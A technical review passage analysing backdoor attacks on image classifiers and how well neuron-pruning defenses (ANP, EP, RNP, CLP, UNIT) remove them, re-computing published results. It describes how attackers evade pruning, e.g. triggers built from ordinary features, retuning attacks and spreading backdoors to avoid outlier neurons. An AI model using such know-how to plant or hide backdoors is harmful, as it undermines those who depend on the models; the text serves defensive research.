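Each column of C is the gradient of the output for one clean image, and each column of B is the gradient for one of the n triggered images. The vector r holds the errors on clean images remaining when the clean stage begins. The matrix CᵀB contains the dot product of every clean gradient with every triggered one. If all these products are zero, D is zero and clean training leaves the backdoor in place.

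These results assume squared error and an overparameterized network, meaning one with more weights than training examples. But the published derivation inverts the matrix CCᵀ, which has one row for each weight and can only be inverted if there are at least as many examples as weights. ResNet-18 has far more weights than CIFAR-10 has training images, so it does not meet this condition. The mistake can be repaired, because the standard formula for an overparameterized network inverts CᵀC instead and leads to the same final bound.

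The bound may still be too loose to be useful, because its first factor becomes very large when two clean images have nearly identical gradients. Zhang and colleagues treat this factor as a constant and do not calculate it. They also conclude that large dot products cause clean training to weaken the backdoor, but this does not follow from an upper limit on the error. Squaring the products removes their signs, and positive products can strengthen the backdoor.

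### Real networks and the linear approximation

The linear approximation becomes accurate for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely change during training. Mirzadeh and colleagues found some of the expected behavior in networks of practical size. They trained a wide ResNet on 20 tasks in turn, each consisting of five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10. Making the network eight times as wide reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 37.3 to 29.4 points, and the gradients of different tasks became closer to orthogonal.

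Each task in that experiment lasted only five epochs. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, found that the benefit of width disappeared when they trained wide ResNets to high accuracy on each task. The weights moved a long way even in networks wider than those used in practice. The gradients also changed far more than the linear theory allows in a separate test on part of CIFAR-10. The theorems therefore describe an idealized network, and the BadNets experiment with 100 epochs of clean training is more direct evidence that backdoors persist.

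The measured angle also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem's angle is between each triggered image's output gradient and the total movement of the weights, while the measured angle is between two average loss gradients at a single moment. Suppose two triggered images have output gradients of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and clean training moves the weights by (3, 0). The average gradient, (0, 1), is orthogonal to this movement, yet one image's output rises by 3 and the other's falls by 3.

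*Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* offers a related explanation based on kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity between data points. It hypothesizes that in an effective attack, adding new data has little effect on predictions for points far from that data. This would explain how poisoned images can leave clean accuracy intact. The persistence theorems explain the reverse case, in which clean images leave the backdoor intact. The two ideas are closely connected in a linearized network, because the dot product of two images' gradients measures their similarity.

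### Linearity

To measure linearity, Zhang and colleagues first look for the subnetwork that carries the backdoor. They run triggered images through the network and use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much each neuron in each layer contributes. They keep the top-ranked 3 percent, which is about 144 neurons in ResNet-18.

They then add random Gaussian noise to the subnetwork's inputs and record how each layer's inputs and outputs change. A linear regression predicts the output changes from the input changes. The linearity score is the regression's R², the share of the variation in the output changes that it explains. A score of 1 means a perfect linear fit.

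A backdoor might score highly on linearity because triggers often produce large pre-activations, which lie well inside the straight part of ReLU. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 10 and noise changes it by −1, 0 or 1. The output changes by the same amounts, so R² is 1. If the pre-activation is 0, the output changes by 0, 0 and 1, because ReLU erases the negative value. The best straight-line fit then has an R² of only 0.75.

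The way Zhang and colleagues select neurons may itself raise the linearity score. They choose neurons that contribute strongly on triggered images, and strongly active neurons are the most likely to behave linearly. Selecting a fixed 3 percent of neurons also suits some attacks poorly. EP could disable BadNets by deleting only 2 neurons, so a subnetwork of 144 could include many that have little to do with that backdoor.

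Zhang and colleagues also argue that a flat boundary separates backdoor behavior from clean behavior inside the network, and that this boundary survives clean training. Their proof relies on the observation that the subnetwork is highly linear and on the claim that training it does not conflict with training the rest of the network. That claim is in doubt when the backdoor shares neurons with the clean task.

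### The scores

The table shows most of the scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Instagram attack uses a photo filter as its trigger.

| Attack | Angle at epoch 10 | Angle at epoch 100 | Linearity at epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.37° | 78.79° | 0.99 |
| Trojan | 67.49° | 75.24° | 1.00 |
| Blend | 60.84° | 72.63° | 1.00 |
| SIG | 59.18° | 72.16° | 0.77 |
| Input-aware | 60.56° | 70.72° | 0.99 |
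| SSBA | 62.42° | 69.96° | 1.00 |
| WaNet | 62.30° | 65.44° | 0.82 |
| Instagram | 63.53° | 62.41° | 0.82 |
| Refool | 54.52° | 61.03° | 0.88 |
| Composite | 39.98° | 42.95° | 0.68 |
| No backdoor | 31.07° | 42.27° | 0.47 |

BadNets, which uses a fixed patch as its trigger, scores high on both measures, and Composite, whose trigger is made of ordinary features, scores low on both, as we would expect. SIG has a fairly large angle but low linearity, so the two measures don't always agree.

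Zhang and colleagues treat an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal and cite Mirzadeh and colleagues for this convention, but Mirzadeh and colleagues compare their angles with 90 degrees and do not propose a cutoff of 70. The cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, so a small step along the clean gradient still changes the backdoor loss by about a third as much as a step of the same length along the backdoor gradient.

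The text also lists SIG and WaNet among the attacks below 65 degrees, but their scores in the table are 72.16 and 65.44. Zhu and colleagues later cited this work when they called SIG a low-orthogonality attack. Under the 70-degree convention, SIG is a high-orthogonality attack with low linearity.

Small differences between attacks may not mean much, since the scores have no error bars and can vary between similar runs. Two of the additional experiments include a network trained with the WaNet trigger at a poisoning rate of 10 percent and full confidence in the target label. The settings appear to be identical, but the angle is 59.79 degrees in one experiment and 73.76 in the other. For Blend, the corresponding angles are 72.82 and 78.64. The 14-degree difference for WaNet is larger than the gap between Refool and Blend in the main table.

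The angle also depends on the network's design, so it is not a property of the attack alone. With BadNets, replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smoother function, lowered the angle from 78.79 to 47.07 degrees, although the ASR was still 100 percent. The angle was 59.71 degrees in a small network with four convolutional layers and 76.19 degrees in one with eight. Linearity stayed at 0.99 in all these networks.

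The clean network's angle of 42.27 degrees is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues do not say what served as its backdoor task. If they compared two batches of ordinary images, the true angle should be close to zero, and most of the 42 degrees would come from random differences between the batches. Noise of this size would also multiply every other cosine by about 0.74, the cosine of 42.27 degrees, because random noise in a network with millions of weights is nearly orthogonal to everything. A true angle of 60 degrees would appear as 68. Noise could also help explain why most angles grew between epochs 10 and 100, since the gradients shrink as the network fits its training data.

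One experiment suggests that the angle responds to shared features. Zhang and colleagues trained networks in which the trigger worked only on images from one chosen class, so the backdoor depended on recognizing that class as well as the trigger. The angles fell to between 47 and 53 degrees for the BadNets, Blend and WaNet triggers. The drop for BadNets was about 30 degrees, much larger than the variation between its ordinary runs.

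### From the whole network to single neurons

On their project page, Zhang and colleagues describe the angle as indicating how distinct the backdoor is from normal operation. They hypothesize that pruning is highly effective against attacks with high orthogonality because the backdoor neurons are then easier to separate from the ordinary ones. The persistence theorems do not establish this, because they compare a network's outputs before and after clean training and do not address individual neurons.

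The clean and backdoor tasks can have orthogonal gradients and still share every neuron. Suppose a network has two neurons with one weight each, and the gradients are (1, 1) for the clean task and (1, −1) for the backdoor. Their dot product is zero, so the angle between them is 90 degrees, but both tasks depend on both weights. Fine-tuning could move the weights along the backdoor gradient without affecting the clean task, at least for a small step. Pruning can only set weights to zero, and zeroing either one affects both tasks.

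Even when the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients is small, there may be a neuron that pruning could safely remove. Suppose there are three weights, the clean gradient is (2, 1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (2, 0, 1). The angle is only 37 degrees because both tasks depend heavily on the first weight. But the third weight affects only the backdoor, so if the backdoor can't work without it, deleting its neuron would remove the backdoor without harming clean accuracy.

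Gradients also don't measure a neuron's importance, because they measure how the loss responds to a small change in a weight, whereas pruning removes the weight completely. When a network already labels triggered images with near certainty, the gradient for a backdoor neuron can be close to zero even though removing the neuron would disable the backdoor.

A single angle for the whole network therefore cannot show which neurons the two tasks share, or how many. Calculating the two tasks' gradients separately for each filter would show where both are large. A more direct test would be to delete each neuron in turn and measure the effect on clean accuracy and the ASR. The published scores come from neither method, so a low angle is at most indirect evidence of shared neurons.

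Orthogonality relates more clearly to defenses that adjust weights. Zhu and colleagues add a third stage to the framework, in which the defender trains the network to unlearn the backdoor. Under the same linear approximation, they argue that this training should directly oppose the change that created the backdoor while staying orthogonal to the clean task. Both are possible only if the backdoor and the clean task are orthogonal, and they acknowledge that in practice the two often are not.

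### Linearity, EP and CLP

Zhang and colleagues connect linearity mainly to two kinds of defense, neither of which prunes neurons. Statistical defenses look for poisoned images that form a separate cluster in the network's internal features. Weight analysis trains a classifier to recognize backdoored networks from their weights. It identified networks with a patch trigger perfectly but did little better than chance on WaNet, which has lower linearity. The comparison included only two pruning methods, fine-pruning and ANP, and the hypothesis about them concerns orthogonality.

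Any link between linearity and EP or CLP is therefore an inference. Like the statistical defenses, EP looks for triggered images that form a second group, but only within single neurons. A cluster can be visible across many neurons together without being visible in any one of them. A high R² doesn't guarantee two groups either, since a neuron can respond linearly to small changes and still give clean and triggered images similar values.

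CLP uses a neuron's weights to score how strongly it can magnify a change in its input. R², the linearity score, measures only how well a straight line fits. A neuron that multiplies its input by 0.1 and one that multiplies it by 10 both have an R² of 1, but CLP gives the second a score 100 times as high. Low linearity could accompany a backdoor that EP or CLP struggles to find, but R² doesn't measure the property that either method uses.

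## How pruning fares when backdoor and clean behavior overlap

If backdoors with low orthogonality are hard to prune, pruning should leave a higher ASR when the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients is small. Zhang and colleagues tested fine-pruning and ANP, but not EP, RNP or CLP, on networks with a wide range of angles. Zhu and colleagues tested ANP, EP, RNP and CLP against three attacks that they describe as having low orthogonality, but they didn't measure the angles. So neither study shows how EP, RNP or CLP performs at a measured angle.

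### Fine-pruning and ANP on 13 attacks

The table lists the 13 attacks that Zhang and colleagues both scored and tried to remove, ordered from the smallest angle to the largest. The last four columns give the ASR after each defense, which was at least 88 percent in every network before any defense was applied. The angles and linearity scores come from CIFAR-10 networks only.

Three of the attacks are new here. DFST changes the style of the whole image, as a photo filter does. LIRA trains a network to generate faint noise as the trigger. Dynamic varies a patch trigger and is different from the input-aware attack that is sometimes also called Dynamic.

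| Attack | Angle | Linearity | CIFAR-10, fine-pruning | CIFAR-10, ANP | GTSRB, fine-pruning | GTSRB, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 42.95° | 0.68 | 91.27% | 94.90% | 67.14% | 73.39% |
| Refool | 61.03° | 0.88 | 99.87% | 94.27% | 74.29% | 92.63% |
| Instagram | 62.41° | 0.82 | 0.58% | 3.46% | 77.79% | 0.04% |
| DFST | 64.47° | 0.79 | 0.14% | 16.47% | 64.92% | 69.44% |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 0.82 | 1.86% | 1.74% | 8.57% | 0.08% |
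| SSBA | 69.96° | 1.00 | 0.02% | 2.23% | 0.04% | 9.87% |
| Input-aware | 70.72° | 0.99 | 1.50% | 2.38% | 0.01% | 9.92% |
| SIG | 72.16° | 0.77 | 79.08% | 0.88% | 59.49% | 86.20% |
| Blend | 72.63° | 1.00 | 5.93% | 14.10% | 4.38% | 18.01% |
| LIRA | 72.78° | 1.00 | 60.37% | 21.69% | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| Dynamic | 73.83° | 0.99 | 0.40% | 4.45% | 0.07% | 0.78% |
| Trojan | 75.24° | 1.00 | 1.86% | 11.87% | 1.51% | 9.97% |
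| BadNets | 78.79° | 0.99 | 1.51% | 3.80% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The two attacks with the smallest angles, Composite and Refool, survived both defenses on both datasets, while BadNets, with the largest angle, survived neither. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis.

The attacks in between fit less well. On CIFAR-10, Instagram's angle is only 1.4 degrees larger than Refool's, yet both defenses removed the Instagram backdoor. LIRA has a large angle and a perfect linearity score, but succeeded 60 percent of the time after fine-pruning. SIG resisted fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 but did not resist ANP, so a single score for the attack cannot explain both results.

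Zhang and colleagues describe the correlation between the scores and the defenses' performance as noteworthy but do not calculate it. A rank correlation does this by comparing two orderings of the same attacks. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of attacks and d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. For ANP on CIFAR-10, ranking the attacks from the smallest angle and from the highest ASR gives a Σd² of 286. The correlation is 1 − 1,716/2,184, or about 0.21. The same calculation for the other tests, adjusted for ties, gives these values:

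| Test | Smaller angle with higher ASR | Lower linearity with higher ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-pruning | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ANP | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| GTSRB, fine-pruning | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GTSRB, ANP | 0.41 | 0.30 |

With 13 attacks, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.56, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Only fine-pruning on GTSRB has a correlation larger than that. The weak correlation for ANP on CIFAR-10 also depends entirely on Composite and Refool. Without those two attacks, it is −0.30, so ANP did slightly worse on attacks with larger angles. The correlation for fine-pruning on GTSRB is still 0.60 without them.

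One of the four tests therefore gives the hypothesis real support, but the two on CIFAR-10 give it little. This is odd, because the angles come from CIFAR-10 networks and should predict the CIFAR-10 results best. The angle and linearity scores also have a rank correlation of 0.64, so these tests can't separate their effects.

We can also check the explanation against clean accuracy, because deleting neurons that serve both tasks should lower it more than deleting neurons that carry only the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, however, ANP lowered accuracy most on Dynamic, by 11.1 points, and by only 2.6 points on Composite. Across the 13 attacks, larger losses tended to go with larger angles (a rank correlation of 0.33). We would expect the opposite if ANP had deleted the neurons carrying each backdoor.

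The clean accuracy of the Composite network trained on GTSRB even rose slightly, from 92.95 percent to 93.73 percent after fine-pruning and to 93.26 percent after ANP. Both defenses must have spared most of the neurons that clean images need, and the backdoor survived. Deleting more neurons might have removed it, but Zhang and colleagues give one result per network instead of a threshold curve, so their figures don't show how much clean accuracy the network would have lost.

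Other kinds of repair also had trouble with these two attacks. NAD, which adjusts weights without deleting neurons, left an ASR of 99.01 percent for Refool and 93.89 percent for Composite on CIFAR-10, so the difficulty of removing these backdoors is not specific to pruning.

### Changing the angle but keeping the trigger

Composite and BadNets differ in much more than their angles, so a better test keeps the trigger fixed and varies the angle. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with a patch, Blend's faint overlay and WaNet's warping, but they tried to repair the resulting networks only with fine-pruning and NAD.

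They lowered the angle in five separate ways. They trained the network to be less confident in the target label, or added images with random noisy triggers and correct labels. Two other methods penalized the network when its activations or its weights differed from those of a clean network. The fifth made the trigger work only on images from one class, so that the network labels cats with the trigger as frogs, for example. Each cell gives the angle and then the ASR after fine-pruning. If a method was tested at several settings, the cell shows the results for the strongest one.

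| Change | Patch | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.99°, 0.98% | 72.82°, 3.94% | 59.79°, 2.78% |
| Lower confidence | 66.42°, 13.82% | 62.61°, 7.44% | 67.40°, 3.50% |
| Noisy triggers with correct labels | 71.94°, 2.14% | 62.11°, 15.25% | 59.51°, 14.01% |
| Activations close to a clean network's | 65.59°, 2.21% | 58.63°, 2.35% | 55.79°, 3.81% |
| Weights close to a clean network's | 74.01°, 4.83% | 61.43°, 2.00% | 54.19°, 2.01% |
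| Cats to frogs only | 49.36°, 50.12% | 49.98°, 22.20% | 49.99°, 8.72% |

Most of the changes raised the attack success rate after fine-pruning. The cat-to-frog backdoors have some of the smallest angles, and two of them are the hardest to remove. This fits the hypothesis, since these backdoors depend on recognizing cats as well as the trigger.

But fine-pruning had very different results on networks with similar angles. A patch that worked only on horses, making the network classify them as trucks, had an angle of 46.87 degrees, smaller than the cat-to-frog patch's, yet fine-pruning reduced its ASR to 9.10 percent. The Blend network with restricted weights is the clearest counterexample. Its angle of 61.43 degrees is almost the same as Refool's, and its linearity of 0.66 is lower than that of any attack in the main comparison. Fine-pruning still reduced its ASR to 2 percent, with a clean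 accuracy of 90.16 percent.

The experiments also changed factors other than the angle. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the patch's target confidence from 1.0 to 0.6, the angle fell by less than one degree, but the ASR after fine-pruning rose from 3.68 to 8.34 percent. Lower confidence may make a backdoor harder to prune for reasons other than the angle.

### ANP, EP, RNP and CLP on Refool, SIG and Narcissus

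Zhu and colleagues compared their defense with eight others, including the four pruning methods. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and VGG19 for GTSRB. They trained each network for 200 epochs, with attacks from BackdoorBench. Most attacks poisoned 10 percent of the training images, but SIG poisoned 2.5 percent (1,250 images on CIFAR-10) and Narcissus poisoned 0.05 percent (25 images on CIFAR-10).

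Every defense could use clean images amounting to 5 percent of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. As in some earlier comparisons, Zhu and colleagues do not mention that EP also needs triggered images. They give no pruning thresholds for the four methods.

Each cell shows clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

| Dataset and attack | No defense | ANP | EP | RNP | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
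| CIFAR-10, Refool | 91.25 / 99.30 | 88.47 / 0.70 | 87.90 / 99.30 | 89.46 / 4.04 | 24.28 / 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 88.81 / 99.44 | 83.87 / 11.95 | 87.50 / 93.88 | 81.81 / 71.91 | 77.05 / 99.66 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 91.18 / 99.78 | 87.10 / 97.52 | 89.68 / 99.98 | 79.54 / 99.48 | 73.08 / 52.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Refool | 49.80 / 99.90 | 47.17 / 20.20 | 48.63 / 92.80 | 48.05 / 0.00 | 41.30 / 99.80 |
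| Tiny-ImageNet, SIG | 51.80 / 96.14 | 48.03 / 91.83 | 50.12 / 96.52 | 39.34 / 96.82 | 48.45 / 98.15 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus | 50.68 / 100.00 | 48.24 / 98.80 | 48.24 / 99.96 | 41.42 / 28.66 | 36.20 / 100.00 |
| GTSRB, Refool | 96.37 / 93.98 | 95.99 / 6.25 | 96.12 / 94.10 | 94.33 / 9.24 | 18.11 / 99.82 |
| GTSRB, SIG | 96.81 / 66.12 | 97.52 / 56.17 | 96.77 / 65.79 | 89.80 / 54.72 | 71.13 / 45.43 |

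EP and CLP failed in all eight tests. ANP and RNP did much better against Refool. RNP removed or nearly removed it on all three datasets and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Zhu and colleagues write that most existing defenses perform poorly against Refool, but their own figures show that ANP and RNP did not.

The SIG and Narcissus backdoors were harder to remove. RNP failed on SIG in every network and reduced clean accuracy by 7 to 12 points each time. It evidently pruned neurons that ordinary images use and left most of the backdoor intact.

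The same CIFAR-10 experiments included BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack and SSBA, which make a useful comparison:

| Method | Average ASR after defense, those five attacks | Average ASR after defense, Refool, SIG and Narcissus | Accuracy points lost, those five | Accuracy points lost, Refool, SIG and Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 2.5% | 36.7% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| EP | 23.8% | 97.7% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
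| RNP | 2.2% | 58.5% | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| CLP | 37.7% | 84.2% | 12.0 | 32.3 |

All four methods left a much higher average ASR for Refool, SIG and Narcissus than for the other attacks. Overlap is one possible reason, but SIG and Narcissus are also the only clean-label attacks in the comparison and have the lowest poisoning rates. It is also unclear whether all three attacks have low orthogonality, since SIG's measured angle is about the same as Blend's and Zhang and colleagues did not score Narcissus.

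EP and CLP also failed on attacks with large angles. On CIFAR-10, Blend still succeeded 54.5 percent of the time after EP and 92.1 percent after CLP. On GTSRB, BadNets still succeeded 96.26 percent of the time after CLP, which also lowered clean accuracy by almost 11 points. If a method fails on BadNets too, its failure on Refool is only weak evidence that overlap is the cause.

Some of the variation comes from the experiments themselves. Zhu and colleagues report ANP's result against the SIG attack on GTSRB in two tables. The figures before pruning are the same in both, but the attack success rate after pruning is 56.17 percent in one and 42.70 percent in the other.

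### Attacks designed to create overlap

Zhu and colleagues also tested ANP and RNP against Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, two attacks designed to give triggered and clean images similar representations inside the network. The attacks do this partly by leaving the correct labels on some triggered training images, so that the trigger alone does not determine the label during training.

On CIFAR-10, ANP lowered Adap-Blend's attack success rate (ASR) from 84.90 to 17.30 percent, with a 3.4-point drop in clean accuracy, and Adap-Patch's from 88.00 to 32.90 percent, with a 7.4-point drop. RNP lowered Adap-Blend's ASR to 12.30 percent but Adap-Patch's only to 73.50 percent, and clean accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points in both cases.

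RNP's results reversed on Tiny-ImageNet, where it left Adap-Blend at 83.80 percent and reduced Adap-Patch to 1.60 percent. Neither attack is therefore consistently resistant to RNP. (The GTSRB figures don't help, because RNP's results for Adap-Patch are identical to its results for BadNets, probably through a copying error.)

A low ASR after pruning may also be temporary. Zhu and colleagues describe a "retuning attack", in which someone trains the repaired network for a few more epochs on a handful of triggered images with the attacker's label and a few clean images. For the CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, this raised the ASR after ANP from 0.60 to only 3.60 percent. For Refool, it raised the ASR from 0.70 to 75.00 percent after ANP and from 4.04 to 26.98 percent after RNP.

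Refool's backdoor may simply be quick to relearn, so its return after ANP doesn't prove that ANP had only hidden it. As an ideal benchmark, Zhu and colleagues ran the same test on a network they had repaired with real triggered images and correct labels, and Refool's ASR returned to 70.80 percent there too. Compared with that benchmark, RNP's repair held up well.

### Conflicts between the tests

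The original papers reported that some of these methods removed SIG or Refool. The table compares those results with the later ones on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and defense | Test | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, fine-pruning | Wu and Wang | 93.64% → 91.64% | 0.32% |
| SIG, fine-pruning | Zhang and colleagues | 93.27% → 91.04% | 79.08% |
| SIG, ANP | Wu and Wang | 93.64% → 93.40% | 0.28% |
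| SIG, ANP | Zhang and colleagues | 93.27% → 86.47% | 0.88% |
| SIG, ANP | Zhu and colleagues | 88.81% → 83.87% | 11.95% |
| Refool, ANP | Zhang and colleagues | 93.29% → 86.14% | 94.27% |
| Refool, ANP | Zhu and colleagues | 91.25% → 88.47% | 0.70% |
| Refool, EP | Zheng and colleagues | 94.24% → 93.35% | 8.90% |
| Refool, EP | Zhu and colleagues | 91.25% → 87.90% | 99.30% |

The disagreement about fine-pruning and SIG probably has little to do with which neurons each team deleted. Wu and Wang found that fine-tuning without pruning reduced SIG's ASR to 0.40 percent, while Zhang and colleagues found that NAD, which also relies on fine-tuning, left it at 96.47 percent. Zhang and colleagues may have fine-tuned more gently, for example with a lower learning rate or fewer steps.

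The two results for ANP on Refool are harder to reconcile. ANP reduced clean accuracy by 7.2 points and left the backdoor almost intact in the earlier test, but removed the backdoor in the later test with a loss of 2.8 points. A different pruning threshold would not normally explain this, because it would raise or lower clean accuracy and ASR together. Either ANP ranked the neurons much better in the later test, or the two Refool networks carried their backdoors differently. The later test used five times as much clean data as ANP's original experiments, which could have improved the ranking. Measuring the angle in the later network would help to decide, since a large angle would favor the second explanation.

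This conflict matters for the overlap hypothesis because Refool is one of only two attacks that produced the positive correlation for ANP on CIFAR-10. If its ASR after ANP had been 0.70 percent, as in the later test, the correlation would have been negative.

EP originally succeeded against Refool, but it had to delete far more neurons than it did for BadNets, so a slightly worse ranking or a stricter cutoff could have left the backdoor working. In the later test, EP lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points without changing the ASR.

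RNP also did worse on SIG and Narcissus than on any attack in its original paper, where no ASR can have been above about 60 percent. But RNP left SIG's ASR unchanged in Lin, Liu and colleagues' tests, which gives some independent support for its failure on that attack. CLP's original tests did not include Refool, SIG or Narcissus, so its results on those attacks here don't contradict the original ones. However, CLP lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy on BadNets in its original tests and 12.7 points here, which suggests that its cutoff did not suit the later networks.

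### How shared neurons mislead each suspicion score

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures of all four methods to the lack of a clear distinction between clean and backdoor neurons, but they did not delete neurons one at a time to confirm this. The scores do show that overlap would affect each method differently.

EP can mistake an ordinary neuron that recognizes frogs for a backdoor neuron, because both have a standardized entropy of about 1.15 if the means of their two groups are 5 apart. Suppose the backdoor uses the frog neuron, and the trigger raises its value as much as a frog does. If 10 percent of the images are poisoned, the upper group grows from 10 to 19 percent of the images, and the entropy falls only to about 1.10. The shared neuron would be hard to delete with EP without also deleting ordinary neurons that recognize a single class.

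Clean-label attacks make this worse. In SIG's training data, every triggered image really belongs to the target class, so neurons that recognize that class respond similarly to triggered and untriggered examples. Those responses form a single group in EP's analysis, whereas an attack that changes labels might have produced two.

EP's failure on Narcissus can be explained without overlap. At a poisoning rate of 0.05 percent, a sample of 500 training images would contain a triggered image only about a quarter of the time. Even if EP used the whole training set and a pure backdoor neuron's clean and triggered means were 5 standard deviations apart, the neuron's entropy would be only about 0.002 below that of an ordinary one.

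ANP relies on perturbations to activate neurons that are dormant on clean images. A neuron shared by backdoor and clean behavior is already active on those images, so perturbing it has much the same effect as perturbing any other useful neuron. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* similarly suggests that perturbations may be a poor way to expose backdoor neurons closely tied to ordinary features.

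When a neuron supports both backdoor and clean behavior, the two terms of ANP's objective conflict. If lowering the neuron's mask would raise the ordinary loss too much, ANP keeps the neuron and the backdoor remains. Otherwise, ANP lowers the mask and clean accuracy falls.

RNP faces the same dilemma during recovery. Take a network that has only two classes, frogs and airplanes, with equal numbers of images. One filter responds both to real airplanes and to the trigger. After unlearning, it adds 5 to the score for "airplane" on every clean image, while the other filters add 2 to "frog" for a frog and 1 to "frog" for an airplane. If the filter's mask is m, the loss on one image of each kind is

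log(1 + e^(5m − 2)) + log(1 + e^(1 − 5m))

Suppose a filter serves both the backdoor and the recognition of airplanes, and the loss RNP minimizes is lowest when the filter's mask, m, is 0.3. A lower mask would help the network classify frogs but make it worse at classifying airplanes. If the filter served only the backdoor, its mask would have ended at zero. RNP deletes filters whose masks are below a pruning threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, it deletes this filter, and the network loses a feature it needs to recognize airplanes. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 keeps the filter but also leaves the backdoor in place.

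CLP scores channels without running images through the network, so whether clean and backdoor behavior share a channel does not directly affect its score. But CLP may miss a backdoor built on existing features, because such a backdoor may not need unusually large weights. Suppose a channel's output has to change by 10 to change the prediction. If a faint trigger changes the channel's input by 0.5, the channel must magnify that change 20 times. If the trigger changes the input by 10, ordinary weights are enough. Composite adds whole objects that the network already recognizes, and Refool adds a reflection across the image, so neither fits CLP's assumption that a trigger is a tiny change with a large effect.

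CLP uses no clean images, so it can prune a shared channel with large weights even when the channel is useful. That could explain why CLP reduced the Refool network's clean accuracy to 24 percent on CIFAR-10, but not why the ASR was still 100 percent. Both results would occur if the network were so badly damaged that it assigned most images to the target class.

### Backdoors without outlying parameters

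An attacker can also make pruning fail without a trigger made of ordinary features. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 common attacks against 17 defenses. Many of the attacks hide the trigger in the image or make the network's internal features look normal, but they still leave prominent backdoor neurons, and defenses that work on the network's parameters mitigated them easily. The paper then shows that an attacker who controls training can avoid such outliers by spreading the backdoor across the network. Every method that deletes a few extreme neurons is vulnerable to this attack, however well it ranks them.

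Cryptographic work has proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that certain simple networks with one hidden layer can contain backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to modern image networks, including a ResNet, but undetectability in these networks is conjectured rather than proved. In the paper's tests, fine-pruning could not remove the backdoor without making the network unusable. EP, ANP, RNP and CLP were not tested.

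An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. If the conjecture is right, no quickly computed suspicion score can reliably tell a backdoored network from a clean one. But a repair that changes every network in the same way, without first deciding which neurons are suspicious, could still disrupt the backdoor.

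## Repair without deleting whole neurons

When one neuron serves both the backdoor and ordinary classification, deleting it lowers clean accuracy, and keeping it may leave the backdoor working. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) call these hybrid neurons and argue that a repair should remove only the part of the neuron's response that the trigger needs. Other researchers have changed individual weights, chosen the neurons to delete more carefully, or looked for the backdoor in combinations of neurons.

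### UNIT: a cap on every neuron

UNIT doesn't try to decide which neurons are suspicious. It gives every neuron a cap σ, learned from clean images, and replaces the neuron's activation a with

min(a, σ)

The idea comes from measurements on ResNet-18 networks with 11 different backdoors. In one layer of each network, Cheng and colleagues selected the 1 percent of neurons that mattered most on triggered images. Triggered images activated these neurons much more strongly than clean images did.

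Suppose a neuron helps to recognize airplanes, and its activation adds directly to the score for "airplane". The activation reaches 2 on clean inputs and 9 on triggered ones. On a triggered photograph of a frog, the other neurons give "frog" a score of 4, so the network predicts "airplane" by 9 to 4. Capping the neuron's activation at 2 changes the prediction to "frog", by 4 to 2.

Pruning the neuron would also correct this answer, but it could make others wrong. On a clean photograph of an airplane, the neuron might contribute 2 to "airplane" while the other neurons contribute 1 to "airplane" and 2 to "frog", so "airplane" correctly wins by 3 to 2. The cap leaves these scores unchanged, but pruning the neuron would make "frog" win by 2 to 1.

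A cap doesn't help if the trigger keeps every neuron within its ordinary range. A backdoor that raises five such neurons to 2 each would add 10 to the score for "airplane" without exceeding any cap.

UNIT starts with loose caps, set at each neuron's mean activation on clean images plus four standard deviations. It then lowers them by minimizing

L(σ) + α · ‖σ‖₁

where L(σ) is the capped network's loss on clean images and ‖σ‖₁ is the sum of the caps. The network's weights stay fixed. After each of 50 steps, UNIT measures accuracy on held-out clean images. If accuracy has fallen by more than 2 points, it halves α to give accuracy more weight. Otherwise, it doubles α to tighten the caps further. This can push the example neuron's cap below 2, which weakens some ordinary responses and costs some clean accuracy.

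Learning a separate cap for each neuron works much better than setting every cap by the same formula. Against DFST, capping every neuron at its mean plus 3.5 standard deviations kept clean accuracy at 90 percent but left an ASR of 20 percent. Lowering the caps to the mean plus 1.5 standard deviations reduced the ASR to 4 percent, but clean accuracy fell to 40 percent. The learned caps also achieved an ASR of about 4 percent, with a clean accuracy of 91.64 percent.

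Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images. The average ASR fell from 98.39 to 3.20 percent and clean accuracy from 94.26 to 91.77 percent. They also tried setting an activation to zero whenever it exceeded its cap, and capping only some of the layers. The table gives the ASR in percent for the six attacks in that comparison.

| Attack | Caps on all layers | Zero above the cap | Caps on first two layers | Caps on last two layers |
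|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.78 | 1.97 | 3.19 | 1.42 |
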